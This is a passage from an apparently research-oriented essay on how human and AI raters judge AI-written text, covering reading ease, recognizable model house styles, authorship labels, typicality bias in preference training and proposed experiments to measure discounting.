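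Davis thinks that participants had the wrong idea of AI poetry, and that five examples of each kind would have corrected it. The feedback results from the Czech study make this plausible. Davis also points out that the human poems were rather difficult and that more popular poets, such as Longfellow or Kipling, might have received higher ratings. About 90 percent of participants read poetry only a few times a year or less, so preferring the easier poems may have been reasonable.

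The easier an AI text is to read, the less likely it is that readers who take ease as a sign of a human author will suspect AI, and so the less likely they are to think of another explanation for that ease.

### Recognizing one model's style

Raters who compare two AI answers usually know that an AI wrote both, so recognizing AI text gives them no reason to prefer either answer. A difference in house style could give them one, because they may have read one style hundreds of times and never seen the other.

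Models have recognizable styles. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) had 34 models from 11 companies write stories, news articles and opinion pieces. They then asked several AI models to name the source of each text, without giving them a list of candidates. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 named the right company for 98 percent of the texts by models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

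The AI models also reported that OpenAI's models hedge their claims, point out gaps in the evidence and often use aphorisms. They described Anthropic's models as treating opposing views charitably, using dry wit and ending quietly. They said Google's models pile up adjectives and clichés, and invent sources and quotations in news articles.

Opus 5.5 could identify which company's model had written a text even when that model was newer than Opus 5.5, but it could not name the exact version of any model released in 2026. A company's style therefore seems to carry over between versions, so a rater might find even a new model's answers familiar. Styles can also spread between companies. Opus 5.5 and two other AI models attributed at least 89 percent of the texts by Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, to Anthropic's Claude. Desai and colleagues note that this fits reports that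 Moonshot trained its models on Claude's output.

Whether people can do the same is much less certain. AI models may rely on details that few people notice, such as the spaces around a dash or the shape of quotation marks. The closest test with people is Russell and colleagues' second experiment, in which the five frequent users, who mostly knew ChatGPT, judged articles by Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

The readers' majority vote was right about all 60 articles. But one reader, who had never used Claude and relied heavily on typical AI words, flagged only 80 percent of Claude's articles and wrongly flagged 30 percent of the human ones. In the first experiment, the same reader had flagged 97 percent of GPT-4o's articles and none of the human ones. This reader had apparently learned ChatGPT's vocabulary rather than the signs of AI writing in general. Three others who had never used Claude flagged almost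 all of its articles, so they must have learned something that the two models have in common. Nobody asked the readers to tell ChatGPT's articles from Claude's, so we don't know whether they could have.

A rater could discount the ease if they realized that the answer is easy to read because they have read many like it, even if they couldn't name the model that wrote it.

Text from the newest models may also not be especially easy to read. Desai and colleagues cite a 2026 finding by Clark and colleagues that leading models from different companies share a dense style that people find harder to read. The Czech participants read text from an older model, GPT-4o, released in 2024. Raters who are used to the dense style may still read it more easily than newcomers do, so familiarity may partly offset the density. Researchers therefore need to measure how easily people read a house style rather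 than assume that it is easy.

### Preferences when nobody names the author

Ten of the specialists in Wang and colleagues' study also chose which texts they preferred, and they picked the human text about half the time. When they could easily tell which text was human, as with Chinese student essays, they generally preferred it. When this was harder, as with Arabic tweets and Russian summaries, they preferred an AI text at least two-thirds of the time. Wang and colleagues suggest that people are biased toward human writers when they recognize their work, and otherwise go by a first impression that favors AI.

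Another possibility is that the same faults made the AI essays both easier to recognize and less appealing, so recognition itself may not have affected the specialists' preference. The specialists complained that the essays were wordy and shallow, with abrupt transitions, and that everything in them was immediately clear and left nothing to think about.

Specialists who recognized AI text did not always rate it lower. They could almost always tell AI answers from human ones on Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site. The researchers tested answers to emotional questions from the site separately, and three of the four specialists who judged them preferred the AI answers. Some of the human answers were mean-spirited.

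Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, compared two groups of readers: 28 writers from leading American creative writing programs and 516 general readers with college degrees. The writers and three AI models from 2024 each wrote excerpts of up to 450 words in the style of 50 well-known authors, including Han Kang, Salman Rushdie and Margaret Atwood. The AI models received the same instructions as the writers, along with 20 samples of each author's work.

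Readers then saw a human excerpt beside an AI one, without being told which was which. Some judged which was better written, and others which was closer to the author's style. In a second part of the study, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained it further) on the complete works of each of 30 living authors.

The table shows roughly how often readers chose the AI excerpt. Some of the shares are calculated from the published odds ratios.

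| Readers and question | AI with instructions and samples | AI fine-tuned on the author's books |
|---|---|---|
| Trained writers: better written | 27% | 58% |
| Trained writers: closer to the author's style | 29% | 74% |
| General readers: better written | 57% | 70% |
| General readers: closer to the author's style | 51% | 80% |

Trained writers strongly preferred the human excerpts until the researchers fine-tuned the model, but general readers thought the AI excerpts were better written even before the fine-tuning. The general readers hardly agreed with one another, though, so this was only a slight overall tendency. In a blind *New York Times* quiz that Chakrabarty and colleagues cite, more than 86,000 readers compared human and AI passages, and 54 percent preferred the AI ones.

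The trained writers who judged the excerpts had also written the human versions. They never judged their own work, but their training may have given them similar ideas of what good writing sounds like, which would have favored the human excerpts.

Chakrabarty and colleagues also ran the excerpts through Pangram, a program that estimates the likelihood that AI wrote a text. Excerpts with higher scores were much less popular among trained writers, but general readers did not mark them down. Nobody asked the readers whether they suspected AI, so these results don't show that trained writers recognized AI text and penalized it. Pangram and the trained writers may have responded to different features of the text.

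Pangram's scores also add very little to the main result, that trained writers preferred the human excerpts and general readers did not. Pangram never flagged a human excerpt, and it flagged 97 percent of the AI excerpts written from instructions and samples, so its score almost always indicated whether a human or an AI had written the excerpt. Among trained writers, going from the lowest to the highest score cut the odds that an excerpt would win on quality by a factor of about 7.5, and going from a human to an AI author cut them by a factor of about 7.7. Among general readers, both changes raised the odds by a factor of about 1.8.

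Clichés, which were more common in the AI excerpts, are a better clue to the trained writers' reasons. Their density accounted for about 16 percent of the link between Pangram's scores and the trained writers' choices. Fine-tuning reduced the clichés, and Pangram then flagged only 3 percent of the AI excerpts. Readers also favored the fine-tuned excerpts more, but fine-tuning changed the writing itself, so this does not show that they had been penalizing text for being AI-generated.

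Clichés are familiar and therefore probably easy to read. The trained writers may have enjoyed that ease but counted it against the text, as Reber and colleagues suggested art experts do with simple pictures. Or they may have found the phrases dull. Neither reaction would require them to trace the ease to AI, only to have learned that easy phrases of this kind are a sign of poor writing.

General attitudes to AI may have little effect on how people judge a particular text. In the small pilot study *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026), Miletić and Falk had an older ChatGPT model improve passages from research papers published before ChatGPT existed. Twenty specialists compared the two versions and generally rated ChatGPT's as more understandable and more exciting, although they also expressed negative attitudes to language models. Text revised by a model tended to have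 longer and more complex words, which had made readers think less of an author in Oppenheimer's experiments.

### What an author label does

People judge a text differently when they know, or think they know, who wrote it. Haverals and Martin (2026), in *The Human-Authorship Halo*, tested this with Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, a book that tells the same story about a bus passenger in 99 styles. They had GPT-4 write its own version in 30 of the styles. They showed 556 people pairs of versions in five of the styles and asked which one matched the style better. Some people saw no authorship labels, some saw correct labels, and some saw swapped labels.

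| Labels | How often people chose GPT-4's version |
|---|---|
| None | 55.3% |
| Correct | 47.8% |
| Swapped, so that GPT-4's version appeared to be human | 61.5% |

Swapping the labels raised GPT-4's share of the choices by 13.7 percentage points, although the texts were the same. The labels named GPT-4 and Queneau, so Queneau's reputation may explain some of the difference. People took about 116 seconds to decide without labels and about 90 seconds with them. This suggests that they used the labels as a shortcut rather than carefully correcting their judgments, which would probably have taken longer.

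The human label did not always help. One exercise was a lipogram, in which the writer had to avoid the letter "e", and GPT-4's version used the letter nine times. Only 6 of 33 people chose this version when it was labeled as human, compared with 12 of 31 when it was labeled correctly. The samples are very small, but the result suggests that people may pay less attention to a label when the task has a rule they can check.

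AI models that judge text responded to the labels even more strongly. Haverals and Martin gave the same task to 13 models, and swapping the labels raised the share of choices favoring GPT-4's version from 29.8 to 64.1 percent. In a second study, they asked AI judges to explain their choices. When the labels changed, arguments about whether a text followed the rules of its style switched to favoring the other text 30 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent for arguments about clarity. The judges wrote these explanations after choosing, so the explanations may not show how they chose. Still, replacing human raters with AI judges is unlikely to remove the influence of authorship labels.

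### Why a label penalty is not discounting

An AI label can lower ratings for many reasons unrelated to how easy the text is to read. Readers may dislike AI, feel that the author made no effort, or think that a poem about grief is inauthentic if its author has never lost anyone. They may also expect the text to be poor because they believe most AI text is, as in the earlier example of a familiar but mostly poor style.

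Suppose readers would rate an easy text 6 and a hard one 5 if neither had a label. If an AI label makes them dislike both texts, the ratings might fall to 5.5 and 4.5, leaving the gap at 1 point. If the label instead makes them discount how easy a text is to read, only the easy text's rating would fall, to 5.5, and the gap would shrink to half a point. The easy text's rating falls by the same amount in both cases, so researchers who test only easy texts cannot tell dislike from discounting.

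The experiment with Queneau's exercises offers a rough test of discounting, because GPT-4's versions were probably easier to read than his. In the science fiction exercise, for example, Queneau invented alien words such as "vrxtz", while GPT-4 mostly turned the bus into a shuttle. If the AI label only made people discount how easily a text read, it should have lowered ratings of GPT-4's versions and had little effect on ratings of Queneau's.

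The AI label hurt GPT-4's and Queneau's versions by about the same amount. Compared with no labels, correct labels lowered the share for GPT-4's versions by 7.5 percentage points, and swapped labels lowered the share for Queneau's by 6.2. The similar drops suggest a general penalty for AI authorship or a general bonus for human authorship. But the difference between them has a margin of error of nearly 8 points, so the label could also have caused some discounting. Nobody measured how easy the versions were to read.

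Porter and Machery's results support the same conclusion. The AI label lowered ratings of the human poems too, although readers often found those poems hard to understand and so had less ease of reading to discount.

A label can change how easy a text is to read. Haverals and Martin describe a 1991 study by Raymond Gibbs and colleagues in which people read metaphors attributed to either a famous poet or a computer program. People understood a metaphor faster and found it more meaningful when they thought a poet had written it. An AI label might therefore lower ratings by making a text harder to process, even if readers relied on ease as much as before when judging it.

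Also, readers can attribute a text's ease to its AI authorship only if they think AI text is easy to read whether or not it is good. Many of the Czech participants believed almost the opposite. Readers who expect AI text to be stiff but find it easy may give the ease more weight. The same label could then lead some readers to discount the ease and others to give it more weight, and the average rating would show little of either effect.

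These problems also arise when raters recognize a style without any label. A rater who is tired of a model's stock phrases may mark down every answer that contains them, regardless of how easy it is to read. Another may realize that the style is easy to read only because it is familiar, and discount that ease. Both will choose that model's answers less often.

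## What discounting would change in preference data, and how to measure it

Developers train models on raters' choices, so a preference for easy text can shape what a model writes. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) worked out how this training would pass on typicality bias, which is raters' tendency to favor text to which a base model assigns high probability. Their formulas leave out discounting, but it is simple to add.

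### A bonus for probable text

A base model assigns a probability to each token of a text (a word or piece of a word), given the tokens before it. Multiplying these gives the probability of the whole text. The logarithm of that number, the log-probability, is negative and lies closer to zero for more predictable text. Zhang and colleagues suppose that raters choose as if each answer had a reward:

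reward = true usefulness + α × log-probability under the base model

If α is zero, raters judge answers only by usefulness. If α is positive, the more probable of two equally useful answers has the higher reward, and raters choose it more than half the time. Zhang and colleagues expected a positive α because of research on the mere exposure effect and processing fluency, but they did not measure how easy anyone found the answers to read.

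Zhang and colleagues estimated α from the HelpSteer dataset (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2023). About 200 people in the United States gave 37,120 answers separate scores from 0 to 4 for overall helpfulness, correctness and three other qualities. Zhang and colleagues formed 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with the same correctness score, then tested whether the more probable answer tended to get the higher helpfulness score.

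The estimate of α was positive with both base models, at 0.57 for Llama 3.1 405B and 0.65 for GLM 4.5, each with a standard error of about 0.07. When the gap in predictability between two answers was one standard deviation, which is typical, the more predictable answer would win about 59 or 60 percent of the time instead of 50.

Zhang and colleagues also tested five smaller base models on four other preference datasets, and the models assigned the preferred answer a higher probability in 52 to 62 percent of pairs. This evidence is weaker because most of these datasets had no separate correctness scores to match on, and better answers may be more predictable. In one dataset, GPT-4 judged the answers rather than a person.

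### Clarity as another explanation

Answers matched on correctness can still differ in clarity. In HelpSteer, a correct answer has no factual mistakes and covers everything the prompt asked for. Clarity is part of a separate score, coherence, which correlated with helpfulness at 0.63. The more probable of two equally correct answers may be clearer and deserve its higher score, so a positive α does not prove misattribution.

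Wang, Dong and colleagues, who introduced the data that Zhang and colleagues use, used predictability under a base model as an automatic measure of coherence. They therefore treated predictability as a sign of good writing, while Zhang and colleagues treat it as a sign of bias. Both could be partly right, since a text can be predictable because it is well organized or because it is full of stock phrases.

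The pairs could also be matched on coherence. If α then fell to almost zero, clarity could explain most of the preference. But raters who misattribute ease may also give easy answers higher coherence scores, and matching on coherence would then hide some of the bias. They may even score easy answers higher on correctness, since ease makes statements seem truer. In that case, matching on correctness would already have hidden some of the bias, and 0.57 would be too low.

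### From the raters' preference to the model's

Training raises the reward of a model's answers but penalizes the model for moving away from the base model. The size of this penalty is β. The best compromise between the two gives each answer a probability proportional to

base probability × exp(reward / β)

The reward includes α times the logarithm of the base probability. Dividing this by β and taking the exponential turns it into the base probability raised to the power α/β. The formula already contains the base probability once, so for equally useful answers the trained model's probabilities are proportional to the base probabilities raised to the power

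γ = 1 + α/β

Any positive α makes γ greater than 1, which increases the share of the answers that were already most likely. Suppose a base model asked for a joke gives one joke a probability of 0.6 and an equally good one 0.4. If γ is 2, these are squared to 0.36 and 0.16, then rescaled to sum to 1, which gives about 0.69 and 0.31. The extreme case is mode collapse, in which a model gives nearly the same answer every time. Training does not always cause mode collapse, and according to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), some models instead produce answers that are too varied.

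To include discounting, let *d* be the share of the bonus that raters remove, so that α becomes α(1 − *d*). This extension is illustrative and does not come from Zhang and colleagues. The table uses their estimate of 0.57 for α and an assumed β of 0.5.

| Discounting share *d* | α(1 − *d*) | γ | Probability of the likelier joke |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no discounting) | 0.57 | 2.14 | 0.70 |
| 0.5 (half) | 0.29 | 1.57 | 0.65 |
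| 1 (full) | 0 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| 1.5 (overcorrection) | −0.29 | 0.43 | 0.54 |

Full discounting returns the jokes to the base model's probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. If raters overcorrect, they reward a joke for being improbable, and the trained model tells the less likely joke more often than the base model would.

Full discounting may not be ideal, because raters who removed the whole bonus would also be ignoring good writing. Suppose that 0.40 of the 0.57 reflects real clarity and 0.17 reflects ease from unrelated sources. Raters should then remove only about 30 percent of the bonus.

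### How large the change might be

The table probably overstates the effect of discounting on a joke at β = 0.5. The reward formula uses the log-probability of the whole text, but Zhang and colleagues estimated α from the average per token. For a 20-token joke, the total is 20 times the average, so α in the formula should be about 0.03. That makes γ 1.06 and gives the likelier joke a probability of 0.61, so discounting would have little effect.

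A smaller β would make a slight preference among raters matter again. Wang, Dong and colleagues used a β of 0.2 with one method and 0.005 with another when training models to compare with their own. If the rewards were on the same scale as in the formula, a β of 0.2 would give the 20-token joke a γ of 1.14 and the likelier joke a probability of 0.61. With a β of 0.005, the γ would be 6.7 and the probability 0.94. Full discounting would bring both probabilities back to 0.60.

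Some of the predictability comes from an earlier stage of training. In *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026) followed two families of small open models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, through each stage and had every version write short stories. They measured predictability with a base model from the other family. Once the models had learned to imitate example answers, their stories became more predictable per token, by 9 percent for OLMo-2 and 25 percent for Zephyr. After the next stage, which used preference data, the figures were 7 and 24 percent.

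Preference data therefore did not make these models' writing more predictable, and discounting by raters would not have removed the predictability that was already there. Discounting might still have affected variety, because a model's stories can be more or less alike at the same level of predictability.

Developers often use preference data to train a reward model, which predicts raters' choices and scores a language model's answers during its training. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) compared reward models with people on five features of AI text: length, lists, jargon, flattery and vagueness. People were slightly less likely to prefer answers with more of these features (average correlation −0.12), while reward models tended to score such answers higher (+0.36). Even if raters discounted ease, a reward model might still give higher scores for features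 that were common in the answers raters chose.

### Recognizing a style is a different matter

Some of the words that mark text as AI-written are rare in a base model's writing, so house style differs from typicality under a base model. Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, had two versions of Meta's Llama 3.2 continue thousands of medical abstracts. The base version used the adjective "nuanced" 0.6 times per million words, and the version trained with human feedback used it 51 times.

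Juzek and Ward then tested whether people like such words. They made 30 pairs of abstracts that matched in length and content but differed in how many of these words they contained. They chose participants from Africa (90 percent) and Southeast Asia (10 percent) because technology companies often recruit raters in the Global South. In 4,039 comparisons, participants chose the abstract with more of the words 52.4 percent of the time. A bonus for base-model probability would not explain this slight preference, because the base model seldom used these words.

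The preference for abstracts with more AI words disappeared when one of the words was conspicuous. In pairs where one abstract contained "nuanced", participants chose the abstract with more AI words 46.6 percent of the time, compared with 54.5 percent in the other pairs. Juzek and Ward had not planned this comparison, and they say it needs more data. But they had found something similar in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (2024), where participants in India tended to reject abstracts with "delve" in the first sentence but not abstracts with other typical AI words.

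If raters react this way, recognition adds a penalty for certain markers but doesn't change α. A model trained on their choices would learn to avoid "delve" and "nuanced", but its prose would stay just as predictable. A developer who saw those words disappear might wrongly conclude that raters had stopped rewarding smoothness.

When both answers come from the same model, a penalty for its style lowers both rewards equally, so it cannot affect the choice. In HelpSteer, one NVIDIA model wrote all the answers, so raters could have recognized and disliked its style without changing α.

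Raters also have little reason to discount ease of reading when they compare two answers in the same style, because the style explains why both are easy to read but not why one is easier than the other. Discounting should therefore matter more when raters score answers one at a time, or when they compare a familiar style with an unfamiliar one.

### What existing votes leave out

Choices between two answers can completely hide a general drop in ratings, as votes on Chatbot Arena show. On this public website, people compare two anonymous answers and choose one, declare a tie or say that both are bad. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analyzed 1,260,967 votes on models that had not changed between May 2023 and August 2024.

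For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. But in 2024, when most of the voting took place, the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner did not change. Developers often keep only the votes that picked a winner for training, and would have missed the change in voters' standards if they had done so here.

Chen and colleagues attribute the harsher votes to rising expectations as better models appeared. Growing dislike of a familiar style could also have contributed. But newcomers in 2024 were harsher on their first recorded vote, so voters did not need experience on the site itself to become harder to please.

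To detect discounting in such data, a researcher would need to know whether ease influences voters less after they have seen a style many times. A regression in *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) is a starting point. It uses about 137,000 votes from compar:IA, a similar site run by the French government, to estimate how much each feature of an answer affects its chance of winning, after allowing for which AI models wrote the two answers.

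Answers had 16.8 percent higher odds of winning when their vocabulary was one standard deviation more varied, and 11.0 percent higher odds when they had one standard deviation more bold text. Standard readability formulas added little. They rely on simple counts, such as word and sentence length, so they may be a poor measure of how easy the answers felt to read. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that raters always reward text that these formulas rate as easy.

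Zilinskas and colleagues could extend their regression by letting the influence of ease vary with each voter's experience of a style, but the data to do so are missing. The compar:IA site reveals the models' names after each vote, so voters could learn to recognize styles. However, it requires no accounts (Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues, 2026), which makes individual learning hard to track. The Chatbot Arena log identifies repeat voters but does not include the text of the answers.

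### An experiment that separates discounting from dislike

A researcher could instead give raters an explanation for the ease and see how their preferences change. The design has four conditions: easy or hard wording, with or without the explanation. The easy and hard versions of an answer contain the same facts. All raters first read perhaps forty answers in one house style, so that the explanation will be true. Half then read a note saying that answers in this style may feel easy to read because the raters have just read so many. The other half read a note of the same length about something unrelated.

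The explanation should specifically mention ease of reading, because Fang and colleagues found that a general warning about influence had no effect. Raters should also receive no feedback on their scores, because the Czech readers studied by Milička and colleagues changed how they used ease once they learned which of their answers were right.

Both versions must contain the same markers of the house style. If only the easy version had them, raters who disliked the style would give that version lower scores, which would look exactly like discounting. Raters should score one answer at a time, because choices between two answers would hide a drop in scores that affected both.

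The quantity to measure is the ease effect, which is the average rating of the easy answers minus that of the hard ones. The discounting share is then

*d* = 1 − (ease effect with the explanation / ease effect without it)

The table uses invented ratings on a seven-point scale. In every case, raters without the explanation give the easy answers 5.6 and the hard ones 4.8, an ease effect of 0.8.

| How raters respond to the explanation | Easy answers | Hard answers | Ease effect | *d* |
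|---|---|---|---|---|
| They ignore it | 5.6 | 4.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| They discount half the ease | 5.2 | 4.8 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| They discount all of it | 4.8 | 4.8 | 0 | 1 |
| They dislike the style | 5.1 | 4.3 | 0.8 | 0 |
| They dislike the style and discount half the ease | 4.7 | 4.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| They overcorrect | 4.4 | 4.8 | −0.4 | 1.5 |

The reversal in the last row could also mean that raters have come to see ease as a bad sign, so a researcher who found this reversal would need a further test, such as putting some raters under time pressure.

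Writing the two versions is difficult, but a method used by Bharadwaj and colleagues would help. They had a language model rewrite an answer to add a feature, such as jargon, and then rewrite the result to remove it. They compared the two rewrites with each other rather than with the original, so that any side effects of rewriting would be present in both.

Someone must still check that the hard version is not simply worse. Nik Khah and Bahreini tried to produce less predictable stories of equal quality. Asking the model for an improbable story made no difference. Making its choice of words more random did make the stories less predictable, but in one of them a map showed a river that, according to the next line, had not existed for centuries. In a blind comparison of four pairs, the researchers preferred the ordinary story every time. A rater who did the same would be responding to quality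 as well as ease.

Even when the facts are identical, easier wording may be better writing, so raters would be right to keep some of the ease effect. A second experiment could avoid this problem by varying what raters read beforehand instead of the text. Half the raters would read forty answers in one style and half would read forty in another, and then everyone would score the same new answers in both styles. If each group gave higher scores to the style it had already read, the earlier reading would have to be the cause. Ease that comes from earlier reading isn't evidence of quality, so raters who are given the explanation should fully discount that ease.

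In either experiment, researchers should time the reading to confirm that the easy answers are still easier to process after the explanation. They would also need many raters. As a rough guide, *When Readability and Source Retention Diverge* (2026), which used a similar four-way design, had about 300 people rate AI translations. The translations favored either readability or fidelity to the source, and the source text was either simple or complex.

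The effect of translation style on quality ratings depended on the source, and this interaction accounted for about 1.5 percent of the variation in ratings. A standard calculation gives a sample of about 520 participants for an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of that size. The published result only just reached significance, so the true effect may be smaller and the required sample larger. Having each rater score several easy and several hard answers would reduce the number of participants needed. The translation study also found that people rated the more readable version lower when the source was simple, so a pilot should first confirm that easier reading raises ratings.

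### AI judges

Developers increasingly use AI models in place of human raters, and some of these models also favor text they can easily predict. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) found that AI judges gave such text disproportionately high scores, whether or not they had written it. This suggests that they favor their own answers because they find them predictable.

That is probably not the whole explanation. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) compared only answers that were highly predictable to the judge, and judges still favored their own, clearly on a coding test and barely on a health test. The favoritism was stronger when judges recognized an answer as theirs. Discounting would weaken the favoritism in that case, because a judge that recognized its own style would have an explanation for the predictability other than quality.

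Nik Khah and Bahreini tested whether preference training, which teaches a model what raters chose, strengthens its preference for predictable text. They had each version of their models judge pairs of stories written by the other model family. When asked which story was better, no trained version's preference for the more predictable story exceeded its base model's by even one percentage point. With only ten writing prompts, they could not rule out an increase of about five points for the pairs that differed most. The OLMo-2 judges slightly preferred predictable stories at every stage, including before any preference training, so this preference did not come from raters.
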